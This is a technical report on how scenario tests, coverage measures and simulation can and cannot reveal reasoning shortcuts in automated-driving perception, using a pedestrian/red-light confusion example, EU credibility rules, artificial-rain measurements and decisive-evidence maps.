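American manufacturers do not go through these steps, because they certify their own vehicles and no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving was in force as of May 2026. The United States voted for Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member is then expected to start the process of adopting all or part of the text, or to give written notice if it cannot. Sidley considers adoption very unlikely. One difficulty is that federal law requires American standards to be specific and objective, whereas a safety case leaves much to judgement. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and testing, and is taking comments until at least July 2027. For now, federal regulators are most likely to learn of a perception fault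 from crash reports, complaints and their own investigations after the vehicles are on the road.

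## What scenario tests can and cannot reveal

Crash reports reach a regulator only after a fault has affected how a vehicle drives. Tests before approval are similarly limited because they also mainly measure what the vehicle does. A wrong concept can make a vehicle fail these tests only if it causes wrong behaviour in a tested scene. A behavioural test can therefore distinguish two concepts only where the correct behaviour differs between them.

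This principle is an inference from the theory of reasoning shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues proved their counting theorem for training, but the same logic applies to testing. Just as training cannot rule out a concept remapping that gives the right labels on the training data, a set of tests cannot rule out one that gives the right behaviour in the tested scenes. Real networks do not behave exactly like remappings, so a car might brake later or less smoothly for a pedestrian it has misread. A strict test could detect this, but the theory does not guarantee any such sign.

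### Adding a second rule

The 2023 paper extends the counting formula to a model that has to follow several rules with the same concepts. Write β_t(c) for the label that rule t derives from the concept vector c. The number of deterministic remappings with perfect labels is then

N = Σ_{α ∈ A} 1{β_t(α(g)) = β_t(g) for every g in supp(G) and every rule t}

A remapping must now give the right action under every rule, so adding a rule can lower N but never raise it. For example, the car's first rule might be "stop for a red light or a pedestrian", and a tester might add the ambulance's rule, "in an emergency, stop only for a pedestrian".

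| True scene | Ordinary driving | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop |
| Both | Stop | Stop |

The first rule alone allows 27 remappings, 26 of them shortcuts. With both rules, "red light only" and "neither" each have a unique pair of answers. Only "pedestrian only" and "both" still share a pair, so N = 1 × 1 × 2² = 4. One of the four is the identity, and the other three are the shortcuts that would do no harm in the ambulance. All three report pedestrians correctly in every scene, but when a pedestrian is present, one always reports a red light as well, one never does, and one does so only when the light is not red.

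The second rule has this effect only if the emergency tests include pedestrians. If the tester tried the emergency mode only on clear roads and at red lights, N would be 9. Five of the eight remaining shortcuts would send the vehicle towards a pedestrian in an emergency.

Training experiments support the idea that a second rule can determine which concepts a model learns. Marconato and colleagues trained three types of neuro-symbolic model on a few pairs of handwritten digits. Models that learned only to add the digits scored about 0 out of 100 at identifying individual digits, while models that learned to add and multiply scored at least 98. Not every second rule helps this much. In an example from Marconato and colleagues' 2026 overview, a model learns from 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, and also has to determine whether the first digit is larger. It can still read 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 without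 making an error on either task.

An outside tester can rarely add a rule to a finished vehicle. An ordinary car has no emergency mode, and a network that turns images directly into a path has no rule layer to replace, so the tester has to look for situations in normal traffic that call for different behaviour.

### Stricter pass criteria in ordinary traffic

"Stop" covers several behaviours that traffic rules distinguish. At a red light, a car must stop at the line. If there is no red light and a person is crossing some way beyond the line, the car may pass the line and stop before it reaches the person. If the tester records where the car stops as well as whether it stops, "pedestrian only" has its own answer, while "red light only" and "both" share the answer "stop at the line". N is again 4, but a different set of shortcuts remains.

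| What the tests check | Shortcuts that pass | What those shortcuts get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or go | 26 | Red lights, pedestrians or both |
| Stop or go, and the emergency rule | 3 | Red lights, when there is a pedestrian |
| Stop or go, and the stopping place | 3 | Pedestrians, when the light is red |
| All of these | 0 | Nothing |

The three shortcuts in the third row are harmless as long as the car waits at red lights. Two of them would be dangerous in an ambulance, which may drive through a red light, because they can make the perception system miss a pedestrian who is crossing there.

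These counts are based on the assumption that the car uses its concepts to choose where to stop. A car that measures the distance to any obstacle with a separate sensor could stop in the right place for a person it had labelled as a red light. Stopping in the wrong place would therefore be good evidence of a fault, but stopping in the right place would be weaker evidence that the concepts are correct.

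When the car restarts can also be informative. A pedestrian might cross the road and then stand in full view on the far pavement. A car that recognises the person should drive on, while one whose "red light" output stays on whenever a person is visible would keep waiting. It is less useful to test what happens when the light turns green while someone is still crossing, because the car has to stay where it is, and a car that reports the pedestrian as a red light will also stay.

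If a pedestrian crosses while the car has a green light, checking only that the car stops cannot show whether the model mistakes pedestrians for red lights. The test is more useful when the car is turning. The car should then enter the junction and wait before the crossing on the side street, whereas a car that mistakes the pedestrians for a red light might never leave the stop line. In such scenes, a model with this confusion would also have to output a contradictory result, a red and a green light at once. Marconato and colleagues suggest a rule against this combination to stop a model from learning to confuse pedestrians with red lights, provided that the training data include such scenes.

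Software can derive some pass criteria from traffic rules. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models for metamorphic testing, in which testers change a scene in a known way and check whether the car responds as it should. The system took the rule that a green light means go and derived the criterion that a car approaching a junction should keep its speed when a green light is added. That criterion is wrong for a stationary car, which should start moving. A useful criterion must therefore account for what the car was doing before the change.

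### How testers choose scenarios

Testers can start from expert knowledge, such as traffic rules, lists of hazards and the scenarios the law prescribes. They can also use crash data, recorded traffic or an automatic search for failures. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that large amounts of randomly collected driving data let testers estimate how often each scenario occurs and how its speeds and distances vary in real traffic.

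Most of these methods describe traffic as moving objects. In *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026) trained a scenario generator on about 44,600 manoeuvres from 1,735 hours of recordings on German motorways. The generator represents each manoeuvre as 100 time steps, each with the time, the vehicle's sideways position and its speed. It can produce new ways for a car to cut in, but it has no information about what the car looks like.

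Crash and failure records could contain more information about visibility, but scenario-generation tools do not necessarily use it. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) turns historical records into test scenarios but leaves visual conditions to future work. Records of crashes by human drivers may also be a poor guide to faults in automated perception, since a person would not normally mistake a pedestrian for a traffic light.

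A search for failures uses the result of each simulation to choose the next one. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Imran and colleagues, 2025) applies such a search to a logical scenario whose parameters include the speeds of two vehicles and the starting position of one of them. The search first simulates a few settings and measures how dangerous each was, for example by the time to collision. A statistical model then predicts the danger of untested settings and how uncertain each prediction is. The search picks a setting whose predicted danger is high or still uncertain, simulates it, updates the predictions and repeats. It found groups of failures with 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than a complete grid would need.

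The system under test was a motion planner, so it made sense to vary speeds and positions. The same search would not find that a camera network has difficulty detecting people in dark clothing unless someone had made clothing one of the parameters. *SPHINX* (2026) criticizes failure search in general for being limited by the space its designers set up by hand.

### Covering combinations of objects

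Unusual combinations of objects are an obvious place to look for shortcuts, but there are too many to test. The 21 concepts in BDD-OIA, each of which can be present or absent, give 2²¹ = 2,097,152 combinations. *ComOpT* (2021) describes the same problem for scenario categories and addresses it with combinatorial testing, which covers every combination of values for any small group of categories. The tool found many failures in Apollo, Baidu's driving software, including collisions with crossing pedestrians.

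Pairwise testing, the simplest version, requires every pair of concepts to appear in all four possible ways: both present, both absent, and each present without the other. The 21 concepts form 21 × 20 / 2 = 210 pairs, so the tests have to cover 210 × 4 = 840 value pairs. Each scene covers 210 of them, and eight scenes are enough if every combination is physically possible. The first scene contains none of the concepts, and each concept appears in a different set of four of the other seven scenes. There are 35 such sets, enough for the 21 concepts. Any two sets share at least one scene, because 4 + 4 is more than 7, and each contains a scene that the other lacks.

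Real scenes have constraints, since a road cannot be both clear and full of cars. ComOpT therefore includes rules about which combinations are feasible.

*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites evidence that testing combinations of two to four inputs is enough to find more than 90% of software failures. It considers this method a good fit for neural networks that detect objects, but recommends adding random tests because a fault may depend on more factors than the tests combine. The 90% figure also comes from software with discrete inputs. A neural network can fail because of a particular posture, shadow or distance, and a list of concepts groups all of these under the word "pedestrian".

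Pairwise testing is well suited to finding shortcuts that rely on context. If crossings are on the list of concepts, the tests will include a scene with a pedestrian and no crossing, where a detector that needs the crossing may fail. Pairwise testing does not help when a system confuses pedestrians with red lights. In the two-concept example, the four possible scenes cover every pair of values, and all 27 remappings still pass. A tester could run all two million combinations of 21 concepts and still miss a remapping that leaves every required action unchanged.

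### What a series of passes can prove

Kalra and Paddock's calculation for miles also works for tests. If a vehicle fails each test independently with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value for which this probability equals 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

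A thousand passes without a failure suggest that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a car that meets ten pedestrians a day could still fail about once a month. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million passes without a failure.

It is difficult to make simulated tests independent of one another. A tester who runs a thousand versions of a crossing with different speeds but the same computer-generated pedestrian has sampled a thousand speeds but only one appearance. If the software fails to recognise one such pedestrian in five, there is an 80% chance that the tester chose one it recognises, and the car might then pass all thousand tests.

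The limit also applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose one situation in 10,000 involves a pedestrian on a motorway, and the car always fails there. A thousand randomly drawn tests have only about a 10% chance of including such a case. Testers are more likely to find the fault if they include the case deliberately, but hand-picked tests do not give a failure rate for ordinary traffic. Neither does a search that concentrates on dangerous settings.

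Swapping pedestrians and red lights causes no failures under the original rule. For a model that makes this swap, the limit on the failure rate would therefore be correct, but it would not show whether the model had learned the two concepts correctly.

### Searching for perception faults

A search designed only to find collisions may find few that are due to perception. *MoDitector* (2025) tested two existing search methods on Pylot, an open-source driving system with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Each method ran in a simulator for six hours. Perception was the only faulty module in 9 of the 98 collisions found by one method and 6 of the 265 found by the other. In most of the remaining collisions, several modules had made errors before the crash.

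MoDitector looks for collisions caused by one chosen module. For perception, it compares the boxes the software draws around objects with the objects' true positions in the simulator, then favours scenarios in which these errors are large and the other modules' errors are small. Across four driving situations, it found an average of 55.3 collisions it attributed to perception alone. Two existing methods found 18.3 and 13.0, and random scenarios produced 7.7.

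The faults the search can find depend on how it measures errors. Its formula compares the position and size of each box but not the object's label, so a correctly placed box around a pedestrian counts as correct even if the label is wrong. The formula also assigns an error to distant objects even when their boxes are perfect, which may have inflated the count. The four situations were joining and leaving a motorway and turning left and right at junctions without traffic lights, and the search varied the weather and the movements of other vehicles. A confusion between red lights and pedestrians would therefore have had little chance to appear.

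In another experiment, the researchers took 100 runs without failures and randomly enlarged, shrank or moved the boxes. Errors of up to 10% caused failures in 3% of the runs, errors of up to 20% in 6%, and errors of up to 50% in 19%. Many perception errors evidently do no harm in a given scenario, so a pass is weak evidence that perception was accurate.

Perception can have its own pass criteria. The 2021 review describes a method for deciding what each part of the system had to get right by supposing that an ordinary driving scenario ended in an accident and working backwards through the possible causes. Applying such criteria requires access to the perception module's output as well as the car's movements.

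### Changing what the camera sees

Image-editing models let researchers change how a scene looks without changing the traffic. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) applied such changes to simulated roads and exposed failures in four driving models, including some on stretches where the simulator's own tests had found none. Retraining on the altered images reduced misbehaviour by 35.2% on average, and by up to 81.7% in conditions such as fog. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) keeps a car in the picture and generates new surroundings that tend to make an object detector fail, so it directly searches for the context shortcuts that Zlotnikov and colleagues measured.

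Adding a pedestrian to a recorded scene tests whether a planner reacts to people at all. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) applied this test to several planners, checking whether each one changed its path to avoid the pedestrian. Where the pedestrian was on the planned path, only 1.9% of responses were genuine avoidance. The median change in clearance was at most 3 centimetres. Making the scene look like night, which did not call for a new path, moved every planner's path further than adding the pedestrian did.

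The clearance figures come from open-loop tests, so a planner might still have reacted in a later frame. Even so, the comparison reveals differences that a collision count would miss. In the study, one planner is safe because it plans to travel only a short distance, while another covers about as much distance as a human driver without yielding. The first could pass a test that requires it not to hit anyone, even if it never responded to the pedestrian. The results on lighting carried over between places that drive on the left and on the right, but the results on sensitivity to hazards did not.

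A planner can change its path when a hazard appears and still respond incorrectly. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) tested three planners on scenes with inserted hazards. Some planned paths stayed close to the original and ran into the danger area. Others changed too little or in the wrong direction, and some avoided the danger area but passed too close to it.

Even a correct response may not show what the planner recognised. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), a vision-language model proposed edits for 615 of 1,000 scenes, including 193 that turned a green light red and 145 that added a pedestrian. In the examples shown, turning the light red, adding a pedestrian and adding a stop sign each shortened the planned path or added braking. This is good evidence that the planner responds to the edited objects and signals, provided it is not reacting to traces left by the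 editing. But because the responses are similar, braking alone does not show whether the planner distinguishes a person from a red light.

### The case for relying on broad coverage

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, argue that coverage lets testers work out what they have tested, what is missing and when further tests are no longer worthwhile. They sort each simulated run into categories such as the driving conditions, the type of interaction and the level of risk. Coverage in one dimension is the share of its categories that at least one run has reached. Pairwise coverage is the same share for combinations of categories from two dimensions, and the total is a weighted average:

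Cov = α · Σ_d w_d · Cov_d + (1 − α) · Cov_pair

Here d is a dimension, w_d is its weight, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between single-category coverage and pairwise coverage. With α = 0.5, single-category coverage of 90% and pairwise coverage of 60% give a total of 75%.

Testing can stop once no gaps remain in the required categories, recent runs add little coverage and few new types of failure, the simulator causes few false failures, and the estimated failure rate is precise enough. Even if no run fails, narrowing the 95% range for that rate to between 0 and 1% takes about 300 independent runs.

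Cui and colleagues count what happened in a run rather than what the tester requested. A request for a pedestrian on a rainy night might produce a daytime scene with only vehicles. In their main experiment with a generative simulator, 304 of 360 requests produced complete evidence, and the other 56 produced only partial evidence. A list of planned scenarios can therefore overstate what a manufacturer has tested.

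The theory of shortcuts can also support the view that broad test coverage is sufficient. Each situation that calls for different behaviour rules out some wrong remappings, and real traffic contains many more such situations than the two-concept example. If the tests cover all the behaviour the vehicle will ever need, any remaining confusion has no effect on how it drives. For example, the three shortcuts that remain under the emergency rule never change what the vehicle does under either rule. The experiment with disturbed boxes also suggests that judging perception on its own would flag many errors that do not matter.

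The argument is sound for a fixed vehicle whose tests include every distinction it will need. It is weaker if the manufacturer later adds a driving mode, extends the ODD or reuses the perception software in another vehicle, because a harmless confusion can then become dangerous, as it did in the ambulance example. The coverage measure would not reveal this in advance, because its categories describe the traffic, the vehicle's behaviour and the outcome, but not what the perception software reported. A run in which the software recognised a pedestrian and one in which it reported a red light can therefore count as the same result.

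## Which parts of perception a simulation tests

Some simulated tests bypass the perception software. The simulator passes the position of every pedestrian directly to the software that plans the car's path. Such tests can test braking well, but they provide no evidence about perception.

### Where the simulator connects

A simulator can feed a driving system at several points.

| What the simulator supplies | Does the perception network run? | What the test leaves out |
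|---|---|---|
| A list of objects with their positions and speeds | No | All of perception |
| A simulated sensor signal, such as a computer-generated camera image | Yes | The real camera and the real scene |
| Images on a screen in front of a real camera | Yes | The real scene |
| Virtual traffic around a real vehicle | Yes, but it processes the virtual traffic only if the sensor signal includes it | Real road users |

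When a simulation gives the planner an object list, the label "pedestrian" is correct by construction. The test can show that the planner stops when the list contains a pedestrian. But no number of these tests can reveal a shortcut that makes a perception network report pedestrians as red lights, because the tests don't run the network. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) also warn that testing a planner with idealised detections leaves open how realistic perception errors would affect it.

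Testers can add errors to the list, but the errors need to follow the same pattern as the network's. Suppose a network misses 10% of pedestrians. If a tester deletes each pedestrian from each frame independently with a probability of 0.1, the chance that a given person disappears for ten frames in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, so the deletions will hardly affect the planner. If the network misses 10% of pedestrians because they are not on a crossing, the error rate is the same, but those pedestrians may stay undetected in every frame, and the car may hit them.

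End-to-end models may have no point at which a tester could insert an object list, so their tests generally need images. The simulator can send these directly to the software, bypassing the camera, or show them on a screen in front of a real camera. Using a screen includes the effects of the camera's lens and electronics, but the camera still records a flat, glowing surface. This method is rare. Of the 179 studies in the survey that tried to reduce the difference between simulation and reality, three put a real camera in the loop, while 28 used a real vehicle on a road or track with simulated surroundings.

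A test with a real vehicle may reveal less about perception than one on a desktop computer. If a virtual pedestrian exists only in the object list, the car's cameras record an empty track. The perception network still runs, but the car brakes because of the list. If the simulator instead inserts the pedestrian into the camera image, the network has to detect the pedestrian.

The usual names for these set-ups do not indicate which parts of perception each one tests. The European Commission defines hardware-in-the-loop testing as running the final software on the final hardware of a vehicle subsystem, with its inputs and outputs connected to a simulation. Those inputs could be images or objects. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore classified perception separately from the road, the traffic, and the vehicle's position, movement and control computer. In 51 of the 235 studies, the set-up had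 no perception component.

### Three ways to make the images

A game engine draws each frame from three-dimensional models of roads, vehicles and people, using formulas for the light and the camera. CARLA, a driving simulator that works this way, was the most common in the survey, used in 45 studies.

A simulator can leave out a cue because nobody modelled it. If a detector often finds people at night by their reflections on a wet road, it may fail in a simulator that does not draw reflections, and so appear worse than it is. A simulator can also add cues. One with 20 pedestrian models gives the network only 20 bodies to recognise, perhaps with sharper outlines than real people have.

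Lambertenghi and colleagues compared a camera recording with a similar simulated scene and found differences in general appearance, vehicle models, road markings and the depiction of road users. If a detector relies on crossings to find pedestrians, crisp simulated stripes might help it find people it would miss where the paint has worn away. The simulation can also repeat the pattern behind this shortcut if its pedestrians cross only at crossings.

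In neural reconstruction, software fits a three-dimensional model to images from a recorded drive, then draws the scene from new positions near the original route. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) consider the remaining gap between simulation and reality to be largely one of appearance, which testers can partly measure by comparing the generated images with the recording. They cannot make this comparison for views the camera never recorded, so the images are hardest to check when the system under test leaves the human driver's path.

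Reconstruction also preserves the correlations in the recording. If everyone in the recorded street used the crossing, everyone in the reconstruction will too. A tester can move a pedestrian to the middle of the block, but a missing shadow or a blurred edge could then become a new cue for the perception system.

A generative world model is a neural network that learns from recorded driving to predict the next images from the current ones and the car's action. It does not need a stored copy of the street. Oefinger and colleagues write the prediction as p(o′ | o, a), the probability of the next observation o′ given the current observation o and the action a. The prediction is reliable only for combinations of o and a that occur in the recordings.

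Human drivers rarely accelerate towards a pedestrian, so if the system under test does so, the world model has few examples of what happens next. This is a serious limitation for safety tests. The world model might make the pedestrian step back, because the road in front of an accelerating car is usually clear in the recordings. It might also draw a red light in front of a braking car, because the two often occur together. If the driving model braked because it mistook a pedestrian for a red light, the simulator would then add the red light that the driving model had wrongly reported. Both examples are hypothetical, and Oefinger and colleagues did not test for either effect.

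### The credibility assessment

A manufacturer that wants to use simulation results for EU approval must show that the simulation is credible. The European Commission set out the steps for doing so in its 2022 regulation and did not change them in its 2026 amendment. The manufacturer documents the steps in a "simulation handbook", which the authority assesses.

The assessment begins with how the manufacturer manages its toolchain, the combination of simulation tools it uses. The manufacturer must record what changed in each release, keep every version that produced data for approval, and make each result traceable to the version that produced it. It must also document the data behind the models and explain why it trusts the skills of the people who validate and use those models.

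Next, the manufacturer states the simulation's purpose, assumptions, limits and required accuracy. It also has to justify the difference from reality that it considers acceptable. At this step, an authority can find out whether the assessment covers perception. A toolchain that supplies object lists can pass every later step if its declared purpose is to test planning. Its results may then be credible, but they do not show whether perception relies on shortcuts.

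Verification checks that the simulation software calculates correctly. The manufacturer looks for errors in the code, estimates numerical errors such as rounding, and varies the inputs to find which ones most influence the results. This last step, sensitivity analysis, could expose a shortcut if the perception network is part of the simulation. For example, the manufacturer might erase the painted crossing and find that the car no longer brakes for pedestrians. But the European Commission does not specifically ask for this change, and a manufacturer could instead vary tyre friction, sensor noise and lighting.

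In validation, the manufacturer compares the simulation with the real world. The Commission gives three groups of quantities as examples:

- rates, such as how often the system detects an object
- changes over time in position, speed and acceleration
- distances, time to collision and the moment when braking begins

Depending on the simulation's purpose, the manufacturer can validate the sensor models, the vehicle model or the complete simulation. The authority reviews the results and may carry out its own physical tests.

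None of the listed quantities measures what evidence in the image a network uses. The detection rate comes closest, but equal rates can hide disagreement about which pedestrians are detected. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 pedestrians on a test track and 90 of 100 in matching simulated scenes. The results match in every scene if it misses the same ten people both times, but differ in 20 scenes if it misses ten different people. In ten of those 20, the detector finds a person in simulation whom it missed on the track. Even a match in every scene would not establish mechanism parity, which means that the network relies on the same evidence in simulation as on the track.

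In the final step, the manufacturer estimates the uncertainty in the simulation's inputs, model parameters and structure, calculates the combined effect on the results, and adds a safety margin where necessary. If a simulated car stops 2 metres before a pedestrian and the uncertainty is half a metre, the margin is comfortable. But if the network recognises the simulated pedestrian and would miss a real one, the half-metre estimate is wrong, because the real car may not brake at all. The Commission asks manufacturers to distinguish random variation from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. An unknown difference between how the network responds to simulated and real images is of the second kind, and repeating the simulation will not reduce it.

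*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), published by the Commission's research centre, gives more detailed advice in a long appendix on the credibility of simulation. The advice is voluntary, and manufacturers may demonstrate compliance in other ways.

The UN rules also treat credibility as a condition for using test results. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, manufacturers have to demonstrate it for track and road tests as well as simulations. This is sensible, since a track can also differ from a real street. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* lists simulation credibility among the subjects of the accompanying guidance. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, available on EUR-Lex, applies the idea beyond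 driverless vehicles with an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the European Commission presented a list of credibility and testing issues for the next phase of the drafters' work.

Under the EU rules, a manufacturer also cannot obtain approval from simulation alone, and the authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests. These tests cover a stationary pedestrian target, a moving one, traffic lights, and crossings with and without pedestrians, where the ODD includes those situations. The complete perception system therefore runs in at least some tests, although a network might recognise a test dummy by features that real people do not have.

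### What researchers have measured

A simulation can give false confidence, when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, or a false alarm, when the system fails only in simulation. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite experiments in which failures from simulation carried over only partly to the corresponding physical vehicle, and cases in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver assistance system.

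The survey gives no overall figure for the gap, and the studies would be hard to combine because they measure different things. Of the 235 studies, 107 compared sensor data or perception results, 96 compared driving behaviour, 37 compared vehicle dynamics and 34 compared safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 used more than one type of measure, and three used all four. Even those three may not have traced a difference in the images to a different test result.

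Lambertenghi and colleagues note that better images may not change how the car drives, while a slight timing error can change the result of a test in which the car barely stops in time. They also warn that real and synthetic images can look alike but produce different activity inside a network. They recommend running matched tests in simulation and reality and reporting how often each combination of pass and fail occurs. Unlike average detection rates, this would show how often the car passes in simulation but fails in reality.

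### Rain on the test track

Physical tests are also imperfect references, as work on artificial rain shows. In this work, "simulated rain" means water from nozzles, so real sensors get wet and the perception network can run on their signals. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements that the ROADVIEW project made at two test facilities, CARISSMA and PAVIN.

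| Facility | Rain setting (mm/h) | Measured rain (mm/h) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 | −13% |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 | −30% |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 | −38% |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 | +12% |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 | −22% |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 | −18% |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 | −21% |

A manufacturer that relied on the settings could validate its simulation of 50 mm/h against a track test with only 31 mm/h. A match between the results would then be misleading.

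Uneven distribution of the water is a problem as well as the total amount. Xia and colleagues measured an artificial rain field at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and found that the rainfall varied across it at a single setting. The rain on their two preferred test paths was equivalent to 11.5 and 8.3 mm/h of natural rain, so moving a test from one path to the other would change the rainfall by more than a quarter.

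Drop size also matters. In an earlier experiment, a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected fewer points on a target as the artificial rain became heavier, but the number partly recovered at 120 mm/h. The experimenters attributed this to changes in the nozzles, drop sizes and spray pattern. Someone who looked only at the rainfall rate might conclude that the sensor coped better with extreme rain than with somewhat lighter rain.

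To choose a realistic path, Xia and colleagues compare the size and speed of the drops with about 10,000 samples of natural rain. They also check whether the number and reflectivity of lidar points are similar to those in natural rain. The lidar check tests the sensor signal more directly than a rain gauge would, but it would not show whether a camera network recognises a pedestrian by their outline or by the crossing. A change in the rain could obscure one of these cues more than the other.

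### World models as evidence

Oefinger and colleagues argue that a generative world model should itself pass a series of tests before anyone accepts its results as safety evidence. They propose five levels:

- **L0:** The generated video looks realistic.
- **L1:** The simulated world responds to the car's actions.
- **L2:** The developer has declared the conditions and length of time for which the responses are valid, and the simulator refuses inputs outside them.
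- **L3:** Testers can tell whether the simulator or the driving model caused a failure.
- **L4:** Good results in simulation predict good results in reality, within the declared conditions.

They tested two world models, Vista and Epona, on parts of the first three levels, using 400 short clips for each model. A separate network estimated the manoeuvre and the car's path in each generated video.

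| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (Fréchet Video Distance, lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest period with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's videos were more realistic by this measure, but Epona followed commands better, so a developer who chose a simulator by appearance would have picked the one that responded less accurately to the car. Both scored above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight manoeuvres.

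A car braking from 50 km/h at 6 metres per second squared takes 2.3 seconds to stop, and Vista did not stay within the 1.8-metre limit for that long. Epona did, but both models were poor at showing a car stop or start moving. Tests with pedestrians and red lights depend on these manoeuvres.

Two models are too few to establish how often realism and responsiveness diverge. The measuring network also had an average error of 0.77 metres on real clips, although the difference between the models was much larger. More importantly, the researchers compared the generated path with the command, not with what a real car would have done, so neither model met the full requirements of L2.

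Even a simulator at L4 could leave a perception shortcut undetected. A driving model that confuses pedestrians with red lights can stop correctly for either one, in simulation and in reality, so the simulator's prediction of its behavior would be right.

### The case for simulating rare conflicts

Simulation may be the only safe way to test many rare conflicts. Nobody can responsibly send a child out from between parked cars in fog to see whether an automated vehicle stops. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that road testing exposes people to the failures testers are trying to find, while a simulator can repeat a hazardous situation cheaply and run many versions at once. The European Commission also tells testers to avoid significant damage to the vehicle where other means of validation are available.

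Simulation is particularly useful for studying shortcuts. A tester can remove only the crossing and keep the pedestrian, the lighting and the car's speed the same, which would be very difficult on a real street. Cercola and colleagues made this kind of change with an obstacle and found that Alpamayo-1.5 often failed to brake.

This is a strong argument for simulations that run the perception network, but it does not make object lists more informative about perception. It also supports using simulation to find faults more than to rule them out. If a simulated car hits a pedestrian away from a crossing, engineers can recreate the scene on a track with a dummy and check whether the fault is real. If it is not, they have lost some time. If the simulated car stops, they have no particular fault to check, and they still need evidence that the network would respond the same way to a real camera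 image.

Manufacturers could obtain some of this evidence by repeating a random sample of simulated passes on a track. If the system passed all 60 of 60 repeated tests, the upper limit on the share of simulated passes that would fail on the track would be about 3/60, or 5%, with 95% confidence. This estimate would apply only to the kinds of scene in the sample and would still depend on the system responding to a dummy as it would to a person. For conflicts too dangerous to stage even with a dummy, engineers would have to extrapolate from milder versions.

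## Comparing what a model relies on in real and simulated images

Repeating simulated tests on a track shows whether a car gets the same result in both places, but not whether it relies on the same evidence. This matters for scenes tested only in simulation. If a steering model follows the lane markings in a real image but an artefact in the sky in the simulated copy, it may output the same steering angle for both images in one scene and different angles in the next.

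*Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) defines four ways a synthetic image can be faithful to a real one. The pixels, the network's internal activity or its outputs can match, or its mistakes can raise the same safety concerns. By the last definition, it doesn't matter if a simulator badly draws a pedestrian who is 200 metres ahead of a slow car.

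None of the four isolates the part of the image that determines the output. Internal activity comes closest, but much of it may have no influence on the output. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed comparing only the evidence that determines the output, as a test of mechanism parity. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, November 2026) tested the idea in more detail.

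### How to make a decisive-evidence map

The method keeps the system under test fixed and searches for a small change to the image that shifts the system's output. The decisive-evidence map shows where in the image that change is.

The software first reduces the output to a single number, s(x). For a steering model, this is the predicted steering value. For a model that marks the drivable road, it is the average probability that a pixel is drivable. The software then sets a target 0.1 away from the current value and adjusts the pixels step by step to minimise

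J = (s(x′) − s_target)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′)

Here x is the original image and x′ the altered one. The first term moves the output towards the target, and the second keeps the change small. The third, total variation, keeps the altered image smooth, and w and λ set the weights. After 60 or 80 steps, the software considers every altered image that achieved at least 80% of the intended shift and keeps the one with the smallest average change, x*. If none qualifies, it keeps the one that shifted the output most. The map is the absolute change at each pixel, averaged over the three colour channels:

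M(x) = ⅓ Σ_channels |x* − x|

For example, if a model predicts a steering value of 0.30, any altered image that shifts this value by at least 0.08 in the intended direction qualifies. If fading a stretch of lane marking is the smallest change that produces this shift, the map will be brightest there. The map shows where the output is sensitive to changes in the image, but not what the model recognises there.

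### The distance between two maps

To compare a real image x_r with its synthetic counterpart x_s, Safaei and colleagues average each map over the cells of a 16 × 16 grid and take the mean squared difference:

DFF(x_r, x_s) = (1/256) Σ_p (M̃(x_r)_p − M̃(x_s)_p)²

M̃ is the averaged map and p is a grid cell. DFF stands for "decisive-feature fidelity", although a higher value means lower fidelity.

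Suppose each map has only four cells, and the real image's map has a value of 0.04 in one cell and zero elsewhere. If the synthetic image's map has the same value in a different cell, the distance is (0.04² + 0.04²)/4 = 0.0008. If it has 0.08 in the same cell, the distance is (0.08 − 0.04)²/4 = 0.0004. The distance therefore increases when the evidence moves to another cell, but also when the model merely needs a larger change in the same cell.

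A second version, C-DFF, compares the maps by scene concept. A separate segmentation network assigns each grid cell to one of 19 classes, such as road, building, sky or pole. The importance of class k is the average map value over its cells:

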